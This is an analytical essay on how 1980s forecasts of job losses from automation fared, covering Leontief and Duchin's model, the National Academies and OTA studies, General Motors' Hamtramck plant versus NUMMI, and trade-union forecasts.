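Leontief and Duchin did warn that if people kept training for the 1978 mix of jobs, more than five million clerical workers and 744,000 managers might be out of work by 1990, while a similar number of other jobs went unfilled. Nothing on this scale happened. About seven million Americans across all occupations were unemployed in 1990, and the unemployment rate was lower for clerical workers than for the workforce as a whole.

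Leontief and Duchin wrote that it was "not yet possible to pass a final verdict" on unemployment in general. According to the publisher's more definite summary of their 1986 book, *The future impact of automation on workers*, they concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy made a smooth transition to the new technology.

Other experts still described the study as pessimistic. The National Academies' *Technology and Employment* (1987), a report by a panel of economists, executives and union leaders, refers to the study's "projections of reduced employment" and endorses another panel's criticism of its "negative outlook". This is a surprising way to describe a scenario in which employment grows by 76 per cent. The panel understood and reported the figures as a comparison of two technologies at the same output, but the phrase "projections of reduced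 employment" leaves the comparison out.

### The record in 2000

About 137 million Americans had jobs in 2000, 43 per cent more than in 1978. This was well below the total in Scenario 3, which had "20 million fewer" workers, yet unemployment was only 4 per cent, the lowest annual rate in three decades. Employment fell short of the model's projection mainly because there were fewer people than its demand forecast required.

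Nobody can check the 20 million figure directly, because it depends on a hypothetical economy without new computers. But productivity statistics give some idea of whether a saving of that size would be dangerous. Needing 11.7 per cent fewer workers for the same output means raising output per worker by 13 per cent over twenty years. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by roughly 40 per cent between 1980 and 2000, through better technology, investment and education combined. Producing the output of 2000 at 1980 productivity would have taken about 50 million more workers. That saving is more than twice as large as Leontief and Duchin's, yet unemployment fell from 7.1 to 4 per cent over the same period.

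The model's predictions for particular occupations were mixed.

| Share of employment | 1978 | Scenario 3, 2000 | Actual, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals and technicians | 15.6% | 19.8% | About 19% |
| Managers | 9.5% | 7.2% | Between 14 and 15% |
| Clerical workers | 17.8% | 11.4% | About 14% |

The actual figures come from the Bureau's household survey, which had since changed its categories, notably by moving cashiers from clerical work to sales. Counting cashiers as clerical workers would raise the clerical share in 2000 to about 16 per cent. On either definition, Leontief and Duchin correctly predicted that the share would fall but expected the fall much too soon. The share reached roughly 11 per cent in the later 2010s.

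They were wrong about managers. The new categories explain part of the difference in the table, but even with the categories held constant, managers rose from about 11 per cent of employment in 1983 to nearly 15 per cent in 2000. When a computer saves a manager hours of collecting figures, the company may ask for more analysis instead of employing fewer managers.

Another weakness was that the model assumed only computers would improve. The National Academies panel noticed that this produced an odd result for farming. Because demand for food grew while farm machinery did not improve, the model projected a need for more farmers. Operatives' share of employment also rose in Scenario 3. In reality, both groups' shares fell, and imports were part of the reason for the fall among operatives.

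The model could not properly account for imports, so in the model every new machine created work for an American manufacturer. The Office of Technology Assessment called this a serious weakness in 1985. It mattered for robots, because imports supplied most of the American robot market by the end of the 1980s.

### Forecasts for clerical workers

Forecasters disagreed most about clerical jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of clerical workers to rise by between 24 and 29 per cent from 1982 to 1995, depending on economic growth. It expected the same increase for secretaries and an increase of 15 to 19 per cent for typists.

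The Bureau estimated employment in each occupation from the output of each industry, so it expected the number of secretaries to grow with the industries that employed them, less a modest adjustment for new technology. It also tended to expect occupations that had shrunk during the recession to recover. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this method greatly underestimated the effect of a fundamental change such as office computing.

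OTA was right, as clerical employment grew by only about 12 per cent between 1983 and 1995, and the numbers of secretaries and typists both fell. Leontief and Duchin did better here. Their assumptions imply that output would roughly double while each unit of output needed only 45 per cent as much work from secretaries, typists and stenographers, so there would be about a tenth fewer of them in 2000 than in the late 1970s. Their number actually fell by more than a quarter. Clerical employment as a whole still grew because companies hired more receptionists, claims adjusters and other people who dealt with the public.

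Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied the tasks of clerical workers in banking and insurance. They estimated how much time technologies such as optical scanning and speech recognition could save on each task, and checked their assumptions with a Delphi survey of people in the two industries. They forecast that by 2000 insurance companies would have 22 per cent fewer clerical workers than in 1980, and banks 10 per cent fewer.

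Looking at tasks was a sensible way to find work that computers could do, but the researchers paid little attention to new products, new jobs or the extra business that lower costs might bring. Cash machines, for example, took over much of a teller's work but also made branches cheaper to run, and banks had roughly as many tellers in 2000 as in 1980.

Hunt and Hunt were as sceptical about office automation as they had been about factory automation. In a 1986 passage quoted in the National Academies report, they found "no empirical evidence of an office productivity revolution" that would displace many clerical workers. They were right about total clerical employment for the rest of the century, although typing jobs declined.

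OTA itself forecast that the number of office jobs would probably peak in the 1990s and then fall. This was very accurate for clerical workers, whose number hardly changed in the 1990s and declined in the following decades. But the forecast covered all office jobs, and the number of managers and professionals kept rising.

### Leontief without the model

Leontief's reputation for predicting unemployment comes mostly from essays. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) gave the example of long-distance telephone calls. Handling a million of them had once taken several thousand operators, then several hundred, and by 1979 only a few dozen. Leontief observed that labour productivity would reach its highest level with one operator left, and become infinite when that operator was discharged.

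The essay argued that shorter hours had prevented this kind of progress from causing unemployment in the past. The average working week in manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, and then stopped falling. Leontief expected that without further reductions, people would have less work whether or not they wanted to work less. The essay proposed a shorter week, with government support for the incomes of people who worked less.

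Leontief made the case again in *The Distribution of Work and Income* (Scientific American, September 1982), with more emphasis on computers. He wrote that earlier machines had replaced muscle, but computers were taking over the work of the human nervous system, in services as well as factories, so past experience was no longer a reliable guide. In a newsletter article the following year, he compared workers to the horses that tractors had replaced. He argued that farmers could not save the horses' jobs by feeding them fewer oats, and that because "horses don't vote", farmers could get rid of them without political trouble.

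Leontief had no American figures to support his 1982 essay. As Ayres and colleagues noted, he praised an Austrian input-output study in it and said that nobody had yet completed a comparable one for the United States. When Leontief and Duchin completed one less than two years later, it projected a shortage of workers. The essay and the model do not strictly contradict each other, since the essay was about the long run and the model stopped in 2000. But the model did not support the idea that unemployment was about to become much worse.

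Leontief made one claim in the essay that later events could test, which was that each business cycle was leaving unemployment higher than the last. This was true at the time, but the pattern then ended. Conversable Economist lists several later periods when the rate was 5.5 per cent or lower. Shorter hours were not the reason, because American factory workers still averaged about 41 hours a week in 2000. If Leontief's explanation had been right, rapid technical progress without a shorter week should have raised unemployment.

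The comparison with horses is weak for a related reason. A farm horse could do little except pull things, so there was no other work for it when a tractor pulled them better. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor 2015) reports that agriculture employed 41 per cent of American workers in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000, and the people who left found other work. The comparison would be much stronger if machines could do nearly everything that people can, the possibility that worried Leontief, but computers were far from that in 2000.

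Leontief's essays influenced how people remember him more than his model did. *The impact of technology on labor markets* (Works, 2017), a Bureau of Labor Statistics summary, names him alongside John Maynard Keynes as an economist who foretold technological unemployment.

### The National Academies' reply

Leontief gave the keynote speech at a 1983 National Academy of Engineering symposium on technology and unemployment, according to *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?*. Sharp disagreement among the speakers helped prompt the National Academies to set up their panel in 1985. Richard Cyert, the president of Carnegie-Mellon, chaired the panel, and the economist David Mowery directed its study.

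The National Academies panel argued mainly that people who feared mass unemployment were ignoring the effect of lower costs. When a machine makes a product cheaper to make, competition lowers the price and customers buy more of it, which creates work. If they don't want more of that product, they can spend the savings on something else. Technology also creates new products. The panel expected these effects to continue to outweigh the labour saved.

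In the two-industry country, robots eliminated 360 jobs. Each additional million dollars of goods for final buyers now requires $1.4 million of goods output and $0.6 million of services, or about 23 workers in total. Final demand for goods, measured at the old prices, would have to rise by 15.5 per cent to bring employment back to 6,200. That is a large increase to expect from a price cut, because robots that save a fifth of the labour in the goods industry reduce its costs by less than a fifth. The savings that customers spend on services would restore some of the jobs. Even if demand for goods alone restored all 360, slightly more than half would be in services, so many displaced factory workers would have to change industries.

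The panel knew that demand in an automating industry does not always rise enough to preserve jobs. Its review of earlier research includes a study by Levy and colleagues (1984) of five industries between 1960 and 1980. Technological change increased employment in coal mining, iron mining and aluminium, but in steel and cars the growth in demand was too small to make up for the labour saved.

Young and Lawson (1986), also in the panel's review, looked at 79 industries between 1972 and 1984. They calculated how many workers each would have needed in 1984 with the technology of 1972, then compared this with the actual number. Labour needed per unit of output had fallen in 65 industries. In 44 of the 79, higher demand more than made up for the labour saved. The method counted jobs lost to imported parts as jobs lost to technology, so technology's actual effect on employment was probably somewhat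 better than these results suggest. The method also could not measure how much of the extra demand came from lower prices, which the panel needed to establish.

Robots alone were too small a change to test either side's view. The panel cited an input-output study by Howell (1985), which estimated that robots would displace between 168,000 and 718,000 jobs by 1990, after subtracting the jobs created by making them. Howell assumed a stock of between 72,000 and 285,000 robots, but the actual stock was about 37,000. At the ratio of jobs to robots in Howell's lowest estimate, 37,000 robots would have displaced about 86,000 jobs, less than 0.1 per cent of national employment.

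The panel's main finding was that current and expected technological change would not significantly increase total unemployment, although some individuals would face "painful and costly adjustments". This was correct for the rest of the century. But interest rates, government spending and slower labour force growth also affected unemployment, so its low level does not prove that the panel was right about the reason. The National Academies report itself says that technology has a limited role in determining total employment.

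Better evidence came much later, when Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor-Displacing?*, studied 28 industries in 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2007. Total employment grew in every country, while the industries with the fastest productivity growth employed a shrinking share of workers. They used productivity growth to measure automation and found that it reduced employment in the industry where it occurred. Job gains in the industries that bought its products, together with higher demand across the economy, more than made up the loss. This fits the panel's argument well, though most of the new jobs were in other industries.

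The panel was less successful on inequality. It found that technological change did not appear to be responsible for the widening gap in household incomes, and pointed instead to changes in families and the workforce. Those changes mattered, but many economists later concluded that computers had also widened the gap in wages by raising demand for educated workers and reducing demand for routine work. Leontief was wrong to expect steadily rising unemployment, but he had better reason to ask who would receive the income the machines produced.

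## What visits to automated factories found

Leontief and Duchin's model needed a single figure for the labour computers would save in each industry. Researchers who visited factories in the 1980s found that the saving depended heavily on which company had bought the machines. General Motors built some of the most automated car plants in the world and had great trouble running them. The most productive car assembly plant in the country was a fairly low-tech one that Toyota managed.

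### Four case studies

For its 1984 assessment, the Office of Technology Assessment hired Harley Shaiken, Sarah Kuhn and Steve Herzenberg of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to visit companies that already relied on programmable automation and study the work there. *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment*, by the same office, describes the visits without naming the companies.

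| Workplace | Employees | Main technology | Length of visit | Workers interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven metalworking shops in Connecticut | 10 to 200 each | Numerically controlled machine tools | Up to a day each | 15 machinists and operators |
| Tractor manufacturer, two plants | 10,000 (at capacity) and 2,500 | Flexible manufacturing system, automated handling | 6 days | 18 |
| Aircraft manufacturer | 40,000 in the division | Computer-aided design, numerically controlled machine tools | 8 days | 38 on the shop floor, 6 engineers and technicians |
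| Car assembly plant | 4,000 | 64 robots, mostly for welding | 3 days | 19 production workers, 3 repairers |

OTA looked for advanced users rather than typical ones. It picked the large companies from a list of about 30, and it chose the shops because they had unusually many numerically controlled machines for their size. Managers or unions chose many of the interviewees. All three large companies had laid off a lot of workers, which may have made those who remained more hostile to the machines than they would have been in a good year. The researchers had the most freedom at the car plant, where they could walk around the body shop and talk to people on their breaks. They spoke to about 30 per cent of the production workers in the area with robots.

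### Bored machinists and anxious repairers

On a conventional lathe, a machinist plans how to make the part and guides the cutting tool. With numerical control, a programmer usually did the planning, while the machinist loaded the metal, started the program and watched. "You can take a chimpanzee, the light goes on, push a button," one machinist said. Some aircraft parts took so long to cut that hours or even days passed between set-ups.

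Machinists still had to pay attention because the program could be wrong, and operators told the researchers that long idle periods made this harder. Among skilled machinists, only those who did some of their own programming felt positive about the machines. Some newer operators, who had less to miss, complained less.

Operators of the tractor company's flexible manufacturing system were less bored, probably because more went wrong. The designers had tried to make human intervention unnecessary, but operators ended up diagnosing faults and making minor repairs. Some of the company's automated systems had problems for years, and workers lost pay as a result. An operator on incentive pay earned about 130 per cent of the standard rate, but only the standard rate while a machine was out of order, a cut of nearly a quarter.

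Maintenance work became more interesting. At the car plant, the people who repaired welding equipment now maintained electrical, hydraulic and robotic machinery and programmed the robots. "This new technology is scary as hell, but I love it," said an electrician at the tractor company. But a fault in one machine could stop many others, and a hasty repair could cause thousands of dollars in damage. In one part of the car plant's body shop, turnover among first-line supervisors reached 150 per cent a year.

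The car plant had spent $60 million on new equipment to build a small car. Robots took over welding that people had done by hand in showers of sparks, a clear improvement. The remaining workers on subassemblies were worse off. They had been able to vary their pace a little, but the new layout tied them to the main line. Managers kept very few parts between one step and the next, so a breakdown soon left people with nothing to do, and afterwards the line ran faster to catch up. The union blamed this pressure for many of the cuts workers suffered.

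The researchers blamed the layout and the small stocks of parts, not the robots. The plant could have kept the same 64 robots and given people more slack. A count of robots, or even of jobs, would not reveal this. The researchers' explanation also fits the work of Robert Karasek, whom OTA cites. He found that strain came from combining heavy demands with little control over the work, and that heavy demands alone did less harm.

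Computers also made it easier to watch workers. The aircraft company had an electronic system that monitored production at 66 machines. In *Fear and Loathing in the Electronic Workplace*, White (1984) reported that a salesman at a Detroit trade show in late 1983 demonstrated factory software to a car worker whom he apparently took for a manager. When asked whether the software could monitor individual workers, the salesman replied, "Oh, absolutely."

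### Who writes the program

The bored machinists were evidence in a larger argument about why companies automate. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble argued that companies had chosen numerical control over a rival technology, record-playback, largely because it gave managers more power. With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. The program therefore depended on the machinist's skill, whereas with numerical control someone in an office could write it. Shaiken, a former machinist, similarly argued that managers of computerised factories in general were designing skill out of jobs so that they could control the people who did them.

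The Air Force paid for numerical control because it wanted aircraft parts with complicated curved surfaces. Machinists could not easily cut these by hand, so record-playback would have had nothing good to record. This is an objection to Noble's history, but it doesn't explain why so many shops later used numerical control to make simple parts.

One shop owner OTA interviewed complained of spending "half my life on my hands and knees" begging skilled workers to stay, and had bought the new machines partly to need fewer of them. All the owners interviewed said they could now run their shops with less skill than before. Still, most of them thought highly skilled people were useful, and most of the managers and machinists thought an operator should learn on conventional machines first. Managers clearly wanted to depend less on skilled machinists, but they had only partly succeeded.

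OTA's conclusion was milder than Shaiken's or Noble's. OTA said nothing in the technology required a particular way of organising work, and it recommended letting machinists write or edit programs, training them to do so, and rotating them between machines. At least one of the seven shops was already trying each of these ideas on a small scale. The visits could not show how common such arrangements were, though, and Shaiken was hardly a neutral observer, since he worked on the case studies and also sat on the assessment's advisory panel.

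Maryellen Kelley's *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) was a much better test. Kelley used a 1986–87 national survey of production managers at randomly sampled plants in 21 industries, and compared plants where blue-collar workers programmed the machines with plants where they didn't. Machinists did at least some of the programming in most plants, and were more likely to do it in small plants with few formal rules.

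This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the deskilling argument, in which managers take programming away from machinists wherever they can. It also suggests that OTA's seven shops were unusual, since the researchers rarely found machinists writing programs there. The shops did a lot of aircraft and military work, where programs could be complicated and sometimes needed official approval. Newer machines also made it easier to edit a program on the shop floor. One weakness in Kelley's evidence is that a manager may say machinists "program" when they only correct an occasional number. But the evidence came from a proper sample, and it supports OTA's view that employers had a choice.

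The argument about skill was also confusing because a factory's workforce can become more skilled on average without anyone's job improving. Suppose a body shop has 90 welders and 10 electricians, and robots replace 40 of the welders. The electricians' share of the workforce rises from 10 to 17 per cent, although their number hasn't changed and the remaining welders may have duller jobs. At the car plant, the ratio of skilled maintenance workers to production workers likewise rose partly because there were fewer production workers.

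### Flexible machines that made the same ten parts

Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School compared flexible manufacturing systems in the United States and Japan in 1986. The machines in the two countries were similar and did similar work. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Seiko shows that time is money* gives the main results.

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Systems studied | 35 | 60 |
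| Different parts made per system | 10 | 93 |
| New products introduced per year | 1 | 22 |
| Share of capacity used | 52% | 84% |

American companies paid extra for machines that could switch between products but rarely used this ability. One Midwestern heavy-equipment manufacturer made only eight different parts a year and discouraged its workers from changing anything. By contrast, a Seiko plant with 150 robots could make 3,000 different watches and switch between them in about 15 seconds. Its 40 workers were engineers who spent their time introducing new products. Jaikumar blamed American managers for running flexible systems like mass-production lines.

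The number of parts is weaker evidence than it looks. A company that sells ten parts in large quantities has no reason to make 93, and watches are very different from heavy equipment. *Flexibility Ratios and Manufacturing Strategy*, a later study of modernising American plants, found that those with a more focused strategy scheduled fewer parts on their flexible systems, whether they were aiming for low cost or high quality. Some of Jaikumar's American companies may therefore have had good reason to make few parts, though they might have done so more cheaply with less flexible machines.

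The unused capacity is harder to excuse. An American system that ran at the Japanese rate would have produced about 60 per cent more with no new machinery. Weak demand may explain some of the difference, as one of the large companies OTA studied was running at half its capacity in 1983 because orders were slack. But forecasts that count machines can seriously overestimate how many workers will be displaced, because a system that runs half the time replaces fewer workers than its specifications suggest.

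*An International Comparison of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Technology* (1987) counted machines, covering 253 plants in four regions. It found that the number of systems was growing exponentially everywhere except Eastern Europe, and concluded that "factory-of-the-future concepts will become widespread soon". That conclusion was mistaken, and Tani made a similar mistake about robots the same year. The number of systems a country had bought was also a poor guide to how much its companies benefited from them.

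### General Motors and the Hamtramck plant

General Motors tried to beat its Japanese competitors with technology, and estimates of the cost range from $40 billion to $90 billion. Assembly Magazine puts its capital spending programme at $40 billion. A University of Texas project gives $42 billion for 1980 to 1987, the Tuck School of Business' *Why Smart Executives Fail* gives nearly $45 billion, and an MIT course text, *What Changed in the 1980s and Why*, gives $50 billion. Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) gives the highest figure.

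Some of these sources treat the whole $42 billion as spending on automation, which can't be right. Even if General Motors had bought all the 14,000 robots it planned to own by 1990, they would have cost about $1.75 billion at Tanner and Adolfson's price of $125,000 for a complete installation, or about 4 per cent of the total. Computers and other automatic machinery would raise the share, but General Motors also had to pay for seven new factories.

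The most notorious of the new plants was Hamtramck, which opened in Detroit in 1985. According to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*, it cost $500 million and had 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles, which are driverless carts that carry parts or car bodies. Lean Blog recounts that Susumu Uchikawa, an adviser from Toyota, had warned General Motors that it was overloading the plant with untested automation and a new workforce at the same time.

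Uchikawa was right. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* cites the car industry analyst Maryann Keller, who saw robots painting each other instead of the cars. Lines stopped for hours while technicians corrected software, and computers sent the wrong body parts to cars. The University of Texas' *Results* reports that other computers monitored the machinery but produced so much data that workers didn't have time to read it and adjust the robots.

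Other new or rebuilt plants had similar trouble. The Christian Science Monitor's *Buick Sets Pace for General Motors* reported that Buick City, in Flint, could in principle make 74 cars an hour but averaged 10 in its first three months. The MIT text describes its author's visits to Hamtramck and another highly automated plant in Delaware, where robots sat idle and too many cars were waiting for repair. On one tour, a guide showed off a "$5 million room" where lasers checked the dimensions of car doors, and workers further down the line were knocking the doors into place with rubber mallets. The supplier already had the same laser equipment, but the operator didn't trust the supplier's numbers.

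By November 1986 General Motors was cutting back its plans for high-tech plants. The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported that two of GM's newest plants employed more people and were less productive than many of its American competitors' older factories. The company had planned to build its next family cars without a moving assembly line, using guided vehicles to carry each car between independent workstations. It went back to an ordinary line because engineers could not get the computers and vehicles working in time. "The software has been a problem," said its chairman, Roger Smith. A shortage of cash was another reason for the cuts.

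The automated plants did improve. Hamtramck's manager, Larry Tibbitts, told IndustryWeek that removing unproved and misapplied technology had helped, but gave most of the credit to involving employees. Defects per car fell by 73 per cent between 1986 and 1991. At Buick City, an employee dated the recovery to April 1987, when managers and workers stopped shouting at each other and began to work differently. These accounts are plausible, but new factories usually improve with practice, and software improves as people correct it. There was no comparable plant with the same robots and the old management, so it isn't possible to say how much each cause contributed.

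General Motors still uses the Hamtramck site, now called Factory Zero, to make electric vehicles. Slashdot's *GM Installs Robots At Flagship EV Factory After Laying Off 1,300 Workers* quotes an Ars Technica report that GM had installed about 50 new robot arms there by June 2026, while 1,300 workers remained laid off. The layoff came before the robots, so they didn't cause it, but they may reduce how many workers the company calls back.

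### The old Fremont plant under Toyota

General Motors closed its assembly plant in Fremont, California, in 1982. About a quarter of the workers had been absent on a typical day, and the union had more than 700 grievances outstanding. Toyota and General Motors reopened the plant in 1984 as a joint venture, New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), with Toyota in charge of production. Eighty-five per cent of the workers it hired had worked for General Motors at Fremont, and the same union represented them.

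*The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) describes how NUMMI worked and reports a comparison by John Krafcik, a former quality engineer at the plant. Krafcik measured the labour needed to assemble a car at NUMMI, at two General Motors plants, and at Takaoka, the Toyota plant in Japan that NUMMI copied. He adjusted the figures for differences in car size, number of welds, amount of automatic welding, optional equipment and workers' breaks.

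| Plant | Hours per car | Hours per car after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors, Framingham | 40.7 | 30.8 |
| General Motors, Fremont (1978) | 43.1 | 29.1 |
| NUMMI (1986) | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| Toyota, Takaoka | 18.0 | 18.0 |

Under Toyota's managers, NUMMI used a third less labour than the old Fremont plant would have needed for a comparable car. In the unadjusted figures, it used less than half as much labour as the old plant, but most of that difference came from the cars, the equipment and the length of breaks. Adjusting for these reduces the difference from 22.3 hours to 9.5. NUMMI's cars were also more reliable, by Consumer Reports' ratings.

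NUMMI got these results with very strict rules. The old plant had 82 industrial engineers to decide how people should do their jobs. NUMMI had none, because small teams of workers wrote the instructions themselves, down to the individual movement. Everyone then had to follow them exactly until the team agreed on a better method. By all accounts, employees worked harder than they had for General Motors but preferred the new plant. Absenteeism fell to about 3 per cent.

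Adler considered several other explanations. Workers may have feared losing their jobs again. At the end of 1983, 40 per cent of those who had lost jobs at Fremont were still unemployed, and those who had found work in other industries had taken pay cuts of about 40 per cent on average. The union's chief negotiator at the plant, George Nano, replied that plenty of factories had closed and reopened without improving, because their managers had not changed. Careful hiring may also have helped, though NUMMI eventually took about three-quarters of the people who applied. And Toyota had already designed the car to be easy to build. Adler wrote that a single case could neither prove nor disprove a theory.

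General Motors studied the plant as well. Lean Blog's *Inside the 1987 NUMMI Management Practices Executive Summary* (2026) describes an internal report that credited NUMMI's success almost entirely to what its managers believed about running a factory. The blog promotes this kind of management, so it is not a neutral source, but the report is still striking because GM's own managers and engineers wrote it while the company was spending billions on new plants.

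People who forecast jobs by counting robots left out changes like this. Suppose a plant makes 200,000 cars a year and each worker puts in 2,000 hours. It would need about 2,900 workers at the old Fremont plant's adjusted figure of 29.1 hours per car, and about 1,960, or 950 fewer, at NUMMI's 19.6 hours. Even if Hamtramck's 260 robots had all worked properly, they would have replaced only 520 workers by Hunt and Hunt's ratio of two jobs per robot. Better management could therefore displace more workers than a plant's robots, although it could also save jobs if the cars sold well.

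NUMMI was a very productive plant, but its sales were disappointing in 1987, and it slowed the line from one car every 54 seconds to one every 78 seconds.

### How well OTA's advice held up

OTA published its assessment in April 1984, before NUMMI or Hamtramck had made a car. It called automation "not a panacea" and said that managers should also consider redesigning products, keeping smaller stocks of parts, and improving jobs and labour relations. General Motors would have saved a great deal of money by following this advice.

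But two of the recommendations could conflict. OTA's researchers named small stocks of parts as one of the main reasons for the pressure on workers at the car plant. A factory that keeps few parts between workstations finds its mistakes sooner and ties up less money, but its workers have less freedom to slow down or take a break. NUMMI also kept small stocks, about two days' worth of parts compared with several weeks at older General Motors plants. OTA acknowledged in general terms that efficiency and satisfying work might conflict, but it didn't point out that its own advice could make jobs worse.

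NUMMI also gives some reason to doubt OTA's hope that more varied and independent work would raise productivity, for which OTA admitted it had only limited evidence. NUMMI's workers had some influence over how they did their jobs, but they repeated a short set of movements about once a minute. Volvo's plant at Uddevalla in Sweden was much closer to what OTA had in mind. Workers there spent 1.5 to 3.5 hours on a single cycle of tasks, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* describes. The two plants support OTA's claim that managers could choose how to organise work, but not the idea that the choice workers would like best is also the most productive.

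The claim that management choices determine the result can also be made to fit any outcome, if managers are judged by whether their automated plant succeeded. To test it properly, researchers had to measure automation and management separately in many plants. Katz (1987) complained that there were no consistent measures for a large sample, and helped survey car plants to supply them.

Krafcik's four-plant comparison also grew into a much larger survey, which MacDuffie and Pil describe in an essay on its history. *From Fixed to Flexible* (MacDuffie and Pil, 1996) reported on 70 assembly plants in 1989 and 88 in 1993 and 1994. Its results are a reason not to treat NUMMI as an argument for avoiding robots. Japanese-owned plants in North America had 6.7 robots for each car they produced per hour, while American-owned plants had 3.2. At 60 cars an hour, that is about 400 robots compared with 190.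 Toyota usually tried to improve the organisation of work before turning to technology, according to Jürgens in *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*, but Japanese companies then bought many machines.

The number of robots was also a poor measure of automation. The Japanese-owned plants had twice as many robots but had automated only slightly more of the production steps (38 per cent compared with 35 per cent in the plants that took part in both rounds). American companies used more fixed machines that did the same welds on one model of car.

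The plants had automated only about 1 per cent of final assembly in the 1989 round and 2 per cent in the 1993 and 1994 round. Final assembly accounted for about half of the labour in the least automated plants. Some companies were removing machines that fitted tyres or doors because they broke down too often. Hamtramck's troubles were extreme, but the whole industry had difficulty automating assembly.

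### What a factory visit leaves out

OTA's researchers visited only ten companies, all advanced users of automation. The country had hundreds of thousands of factories, most of which had no robots, so the researchers' findings can't give a national total for jobs.

Famous plants are even less typical. Reporters went to Hamtramck because its robots were painting each other, and to NUMMI because its results were very good. They had little reason to write about an ordinary factory that bought three robots, had some trouble with them and eventually got its money back, though that may have been the most common result.

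Researchers who visit a working factory also miss the people who no longer work there. Adler interviewed managers, union officials and workers at NUMMI, but about 2,500 of the people General Motors had laid off at Fremont never applied to the new plant. Adler thought they had probably found reasonable alternatives more often than those who did apply. That may be true, but researchers could not check it by visiting NUMMI.

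## What trade unions predicted and bargained for

Trade unions heard from people who had lost their jobs in automated factories and from members whose employers had just ordered a robot, whereas researchers who visited the factories did not. The unions based their forecasts on members' reports, counts of jobs in particular plants and long experience of bargaining. They were right that unionised factories would lose a great many jobs, though robots caused few of the losses. They also expected middle-wage work to shrink and owners to take most of the gains. Both happened, but later than the unions expected, and economists still disagree about why.

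### A machinist's count

Frank Emspak was a machinist at General Electric's plant in Wilmington, Massachusetts, and sat on the executive board of Local 201 of the International Union of Electrical Workers (IUE). In *Guess Who's Stealing Your Dinner* (Emspak 1981), he counted jobs at his own company. Machines that inserted components into circuit boards let one department make the same number of boards with seven fewer people. In another shop, nine machinists ran five conventional machines in April 1977. By May 1980, two of the five were numerically controlled lathes, production had roughly doubled, and seven people worked there.

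The shop had lost two jobs, but at the old rate, twice the output would have needed 18 machinists, so gross displacement was about 11 jobs. Most of those jobs would have gone to people the company never hired, which helps explain why Emspak found it hard to say that any particular person had lost a job to a machine.

Machinists also earned less on the new lathes. Piecework paid 25 to 50 per cent more than the daily rate, but General Electric paid the daily rate on numerically controlled machines. A machinist who moved from piecework to these machines would lose between a fifth and a third of their earnings, which a forecast of job numbers would not show.

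These are good figures, but they cover a handful of jobs at an enormous company, and Emspak chose the examples. He also argued that a plant without modern machines might lose its orders to one that had them and close, and that people would then blame foreign competition. This can happen, but his argument makes technology responsible for job losses whether or not a factory automates, so no count of jobs could disprove it.

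Emspak gave no total. He thought displacing workers was the whole purpose of robots but a by-product of numerical control, and that unemployment would rise if the economy failed to grow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had said that employment could rise alongside technical progress as long as demand increased. Emspak replied that demand was falling in some industries. That was true in 1981, but the Bureau's argument became the relevant one when a long recovery began at the end of 1982.

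General Electric told the local on Thursday 30 October 1980 that it would install a robot the following Monday, although a robot took at least eight months to order and deliver. The robot would clean parts by grit blasting and displace three people. A union committee asked for a delay and four guarantees:

- no layoffs
- average earnings for displaced workers while they retrained for jobs that paid at least as well
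- repair work for union members
- a share of the money saved

The company agreed to meet, but Emspak expected to lose.

*When the Robots Punch In* (Turner, August 1983) reported that the few displaced workers had moved to other jobs. "The workers like it," Emspak said of the robot, because grit blasting was horrible work. At another Massachusetts plant, members of a different union had complained about a furnace room that reached 120 to 130 degrees Fahrenheit. The managers threatened to put in a robot if the complaints continued, and the workers told them to go ahead.

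### The Machinists' bill of rights

In July 1981 William Winpisinger, the president of the International Association of Machinists, told a House subcommittee that employers were dividing the machinist's job between low-skilled operators and a few service specialists, which reduced both the number of jobs and the average level of skill. He blamed the government for supporting narrow vocational courses instead of broad apprenticeships, and for encouraging labour-saving investment without consulting unions. Later evidence from factories only partly supported his deskilling argument.

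Winpisinger's remedy was legislation. The International Association of Machinists' *Workers' Technology Bill of Rights* proposes ten articles for Congress to add to labour law. Employers would have to share the savings from new machines with workers, and could not cut pay when hours were shortened or use the machines to monitor individuals. Workers would have an "absolute right" to take part in every decision about new technology, including decisions to close or move a plant. Employers that made military goods would have to bargain over committees to find civilian uses for their machinery.

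The demand for a say in closures was timely. In June 1981, a month before Winpisinger testified, the Supreme Court ruled in First National Maintenance that an employer did not have to bargain over its decision to close part of its business for purely economic reasons. Once an employer had decided on a closure, unions could still bargain over the effects, such as severance pay.

The most novel article of the bill of rights would have let governments tax machines that displaced workers and caused unemployment. The tax would have been very difficult to calculate, because a tax based on gross displacement would differ from one based on layoffs, and an owner could claim that the factory would have closed without the robots. A foreign factory with the same robots would not have paid the tax on goods it sent to America. Congress never passed the bill of rights.

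### The car workers' forecast

The United Auto Workers (UAW) had a committee on robots, led by Tom Weekley. *US unions* (1980), an article in the trade journal Industrial Robot, described the committee and called the union's view of robots "enlightened", which suggests that the union was not hostile to them.

Unlike the other unions, the UAW also published a numerical forecast. In 1981 it expected its membership in the car industry to fall from one million in 1978 to 800,000 in 1990, even if sales of American cars grew by 1.8 per cent a year. Sales would then be 24 per cent higher and the workforce 20 per cent smaller, so each worker would have to produce about 55 per cent more.

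The union's forecast of job losses seems close to the actual figure, but much of the fall came from weak sales, and the union had assumed that sales would rise. *The shrinking middle class* (Rosenthal, 1985) reports that motor vehicle manufacturers employed 1,005,000 people in 1978. By 1990 they employed about 812,000, a fall of 19 per cent. Americans bought about 9.3 million domestic cars in the peak year. Growth of 1.8 per cent a year would have raised that to roughly 11.5 million by 1990, but they bought about seven million.

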